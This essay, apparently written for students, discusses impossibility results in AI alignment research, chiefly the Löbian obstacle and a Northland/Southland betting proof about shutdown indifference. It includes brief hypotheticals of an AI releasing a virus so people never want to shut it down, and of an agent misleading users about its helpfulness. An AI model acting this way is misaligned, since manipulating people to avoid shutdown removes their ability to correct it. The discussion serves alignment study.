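Suppose we give the dam program the new belief that its theory *T* is sound. If its rule for acting doesn't use that belief, the program still has no proof and still refuses. If the rule does use it, the program is using *T* plus an axiom that *T* is sound. It can then approve a successor that uses *T*, but not one that also uses the axiom, so this is the first step in the chain of trust that runs out.

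The newcomer had thought that adding such an axiom would make the theory inconsistent. The critic explained that adding "*T* is sound" to a sound theory *T* is harmless, and that the problem comes from an axiom that also asserts its own soundness. The newcomer accepted this and proposed agents that hold the larger theory but accept only proofs in *T*. The critic objected that this deliberately makes the successor weaker than the agent that built it. And if the first agent must also act only on proofs in *T*, it can't approve the successor.

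By then they mostly disagreed about the word "trust". The critic said an agent trusts another if it willingly relies on it for critical tasks, which simple proof-based agents fail to do. The newcomer thought any definition under which an agent fails to trust itself must be faulty. The critic later returned to the thread, called it "wrong and silly" to have insisted on a definition that forces the obstacle, and recalled that the original draft says only that Löb's theorem naively seems to present one.

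The concession was generous, and the newcomer was right that confidence in a theory has to come from outside it. But the thread still doesn't contain an agent that can approve its successor. A supervisor could have asked for one at the start by having the newcomer write the new agent's rule for acting next to the old one. It would also have helped to agree on what "trust" meant before arguing about whether the agent had it.

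Students can easily misread the draft. In *The Löbian Obstacle and Why You Should Care*, another reader, who found the draft hard to follow without much background in logic, admits to having been "confidently wrong for at least one month" about it. So it is worth asking a student to explain the proof aloud before discussing ways around it.

### Two conditions that conflict

A student who has proved a theorem is more likely to make the opposite mistake of assuming that the conditions in the proof are the same as the goal. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* (2023) is a good case to study because the proof is short and its commenters disagree about whether its conditions match the goal.

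The post imagines a war between Northland and Southland. An agent can make money by betting on the winner, but its designers want it to be indifferent to who wins, as they might want it to be indifferent to its shutdown button. It places its bet by sending a courier to one of the countries. The courier is so good at persuading kings to surrender that whichever country he visits has only a 10% chance of winning. He also charges an extra 0.1 to carry a bet against the country he visits.

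| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0 | 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 90% | 0.8 |

The proof concerns two conditions:

- *Sane pure bets*: if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher average payoff.
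- *Weak indifference*: if one action pays more than another whether or not the event happens, the agent prefers it.

Weak indifference is meant to stop the agent from paying to influence the event. Each condition looks reasonable, but together they give the agent cyclic preferences. If the courier is going to Northland, sane pure bets requires the agent to prefer a bet on Southland, worth 0.8 instead of 0.1. Weak indifference then requires it to prefer sending the same bet to Southland, because that pays 0.1 more whoever wins. With the courier now going to Southland, sane pure bets requires it to prefer a bet on Northland. Weak indifference then requires it to prefer sending that bet to Northland, which is the action we started with.

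So no agent can satisfy both conditions in every situation without having circular preferences. This helps explain why an agent with Armstrong's compensation will sign terrible contracts. Such an agent satisfies weak indifference, so it has to violate sane pure bets somewhere. A better compensation formula can't prevent this as long as the agent still satisfies weak indifference.

One commenter doubted that designers should want sane pure bets. Suppose an AI has the task of raising human intelligence. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that works sooner and makes everyone love the AI and never want to shut it down. The chance that someone presses the shutdown button is close to zero either way, so sane pure bets requires the AI to prefer the virus. The condition depends only on how likely a press is, not on how the AI made it unlikely.

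Others questioned whether indifference is the right goal. One preferred an agent that wants to shut down whenever its users want it to. Someone replied that such an agent would have a reason to keep its users from wanting to shut it down, either by being helpful or by misleading them about how helpful it is. The proof can't settle this disagreement, which is close to the one between Thorstad and Thornley.

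The post recommends looking for agents that break one of the conditions in a clear and limited way, instead of trying one design after another and being surprised when each fails. It doesn't claim that the shutdown problem is unsolvable. Still, before the student started the proof, a supervisor could have asked them to describe two agents, one that the designers would be happy with and one that would horrify them, and to check both against the conditions. This exercise would probably have brought up the virus quickly.

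### What a failed proposal is worth

In an email that Soares published in 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's first proposal for utility indifference had "completely failed to work", as he and Fallenstein had found. Yudkowsky still counted it as progress, because people had previously mostly joked that it might be dangerous to be the one holding an AI's off switch, and Armstrong's attempt made this an open problem. He expected later researchers to solve the problem first for agents with unlimited computing power, and only much later in a way that works with real machine learning.

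He thought that most of the benefit in the meantime would come from students who know the simple idea and why it fails, and so won't unknowingly build a system on it. This standard is easy to abuse, since people can call almost any failure clarifying. Armstrong's proposal meets it fairly well, because analyzing its failure revealed specific dangers to look for, such as a rigged button and machines that ignore a shutdown command.

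Yudkowsky also warned against judging work by how hard the mathematics looks. He took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was "flailing around" in a subject it didn't yet understand. He predicted that techniques that eventually work in a safe AI will have a core that fits in three paragraphs and makes reviewers think they could have come up with it themselves. Students who need publications have a reason to prefer the difficult proof, so a supervisor may have to tell them that a simple counterexample can be worth more.

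Soares gave a related reason for not accepting the first fix for an obstacle. He compared obstacles such as the Löbian one to symptoms, which are often easy to treat one at a time, and said MIRI wanted to use them to understand the underlying illness. MIRI's work on mathematical uncertainty shows how this can help. One of its methods respected logical relationships by assigning claims known to be mutually exclusive probabilities that add up to at most 1. Another used patterns, so that given many digits of π, it would assign equal probabilities to a distant digit being 5 or 3.

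Soares found neither method very interesting alone, but he was surprised that the simplest ways of getting the two properties seemed incompatible. Attempts to combine the methods' advantages led to logical induction. The researchers would probably have missed it if they had taken the conflict as final or been satisfied with one method. Thornley similarly uses his theorems to decide which properties of an agent to change.

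Soares admitted that choosing which obstacles to pursue depends on mathematical intuition, which is hard to pass on. This is a problem for students, who can't easily tell whether a supervisor's intuition is good. Soares hoped that MIRI's record of solving or failing to solve such problems would make its judgment easier to assess.

In 2017, the person who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work was much less hopeful about MIRI's whole programme of describing ideal reasoning and decision-making, and estimated about a 10% chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI even if it reached maturity. One reason was that nobody seemed to have used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict or fix a problem in a real one. Another was that training AI systems to reason in ways people approve of looked more promising. Defenders of the programme reply that basic theory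 often helps researchers choose their tools, as probability theory did for machine learning. But the most capable systems built since 2017 are trained neural networks, not designs derived from such axioms, which makes the doubt about practical use harder to answer.

### Working through a new barrier

A student who has just proved the result about Northland and Southland should have somebody else check the proof before interpreting it. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers found several gaps in the proof of the main theorem of a MIRI paper, and a MIRI researcher had to publish clarifications. The newcomer who tried to escape Löb's theorem also had to correct a formal argument made earlier in the same thread.

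The next step is to write down the assumptions, including any that don't appear in the statement of the theorem. The Northland proof has at least four:

1. The agent's preferences don't go round in a circle.
2. The agent has a preference in each of the comparisons that the two conditions cover.
3. The probability of an event after an action is a good measure of how the agent has influenced it.
4. The agent may face any combination of payoffs and probabilities, including the one in the table.

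The student can then change the assumptions one at a time to find the one the proof depends on. Allowing circular preferences is unattractive because it exposes an agent to money pumps. Changing the third assumption leads to causal designs like Taylor's. The commenter who came up with the virus proposed a causal design, but Taylor's already makes bad bets.

Another commenter tried to get around the theorem by letting the agent toss a coin between the two actions worth 0.8. The agent then gets 0.8 on average, and each country has a 50% chance of winning. But if one of the actions were worth 0.81, the agent would do better by always choosing it, which would again help one side. The coin works only for these exact numbers, but the theorem concerns an agent that must satisfy both conditions in every situation.

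That leaves the second assumption. Suppose the agent prefers one action to another only if the first pays more whoever wins, and otherwise has a preferential gap. It still prefers to send a bet on Southland to Southland, and a bet on Northland to Northland. But it has no preference between the two bets it could send to the same country, because each pays more under a different winner. Only two of the four preferences remain, so there is no circle. This is about the smallest example that escapes the barrier, and it needs no new mathematics. It also resembles the incomplete preferences that Thornley was exploring in 2024, and a post from that year proposing them as a solution to the shutdown problem links to the Northland proof.

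The student now has to work out what the agent loses by avoiding the barrier. Of the four actions in the table, this agent rejects the two worth 0.8 and keeps the two worth 0.1, so it gives up 0.7 on average. Thorstad complained about a similar loss in neutral agents. Other ways of avoiding the barrier have different drawbacks. One commenter in the thread suggested that the agent should compare bets only by what they pay if nobody presses the button. The person who had posted the proof pointed out that such an agent would risk a million dollars to win a cent if the button stayed unpressed.

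The agent with gaps is worth pursuing if a loss like this is acceptable, because it raises questions the student can answer, such as how large the loss can get and whether training can produce these preferences. If the main worry is the virus, it makes more sense to reformulate the problem, since an agent can satisfy sane pure bets and still do something terrible. The new version would have to distinguish an AI that people don't want to switch off from one that has changed what people want. The seven tests can help the student judge whether the new version has removed the difficulty or moved it elsewhere.

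Stopping is reasonable if every variation fails for the same reason and nobody can suggest a different assumption to change. It can be hard to tell when that point has been reached. Christiano's workshop group would have missed its solution if it had given up after a week of impossibility proofs. A student who does stop should still write up the result, its assumptions and the failed attempts to get around it, so that the next person doesn't have to repeat them.

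Writing down expectations in advance can make the decision less arbitrary. Before Open Philanthropy's reviews, Soares predicted how reviewers would react to each paper. For one paper, he gave a 60% chance of a "meh" from the external reviewers and 20% each for "good" and "bad". A student could record what they expect to find in the next month and what result would make them stop, then go over the predictions with a supervisor when the month is up.

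### What a barrier does not justify

The Northland proof shows that one way of formalizing the goal of a safe off switch is too demanding. A design that violates one of the conditions could still be safe and useful, so the proof is not a reason to abandon the goal.

A barrier can be real even if its conclusion seems absurd. The newcomer compared the Löbian obstacle to the missing dollar riddle, which is solved by explaining why no dollar is missing. That explanation is enough for the riddle because anyone can add up the money and find that it is all there. The equivalent check for the obstacle is to write down an agent and see whether it approves its successor.

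It would also be a mistake to choose or abandon a career because of one theorem. Open Philanthropy's low estimate in 2017 came from comparing a whole research programme with its alternatives. The person who made it still wanted to fund some of the work, partly because so few others would. A student might also consider how neglected the problem is, what they would learn that is useful elsewhere if the barrier turned out to be an artifact, and whether they would have a supervisor who could spot a misreading before they lost a month to it.
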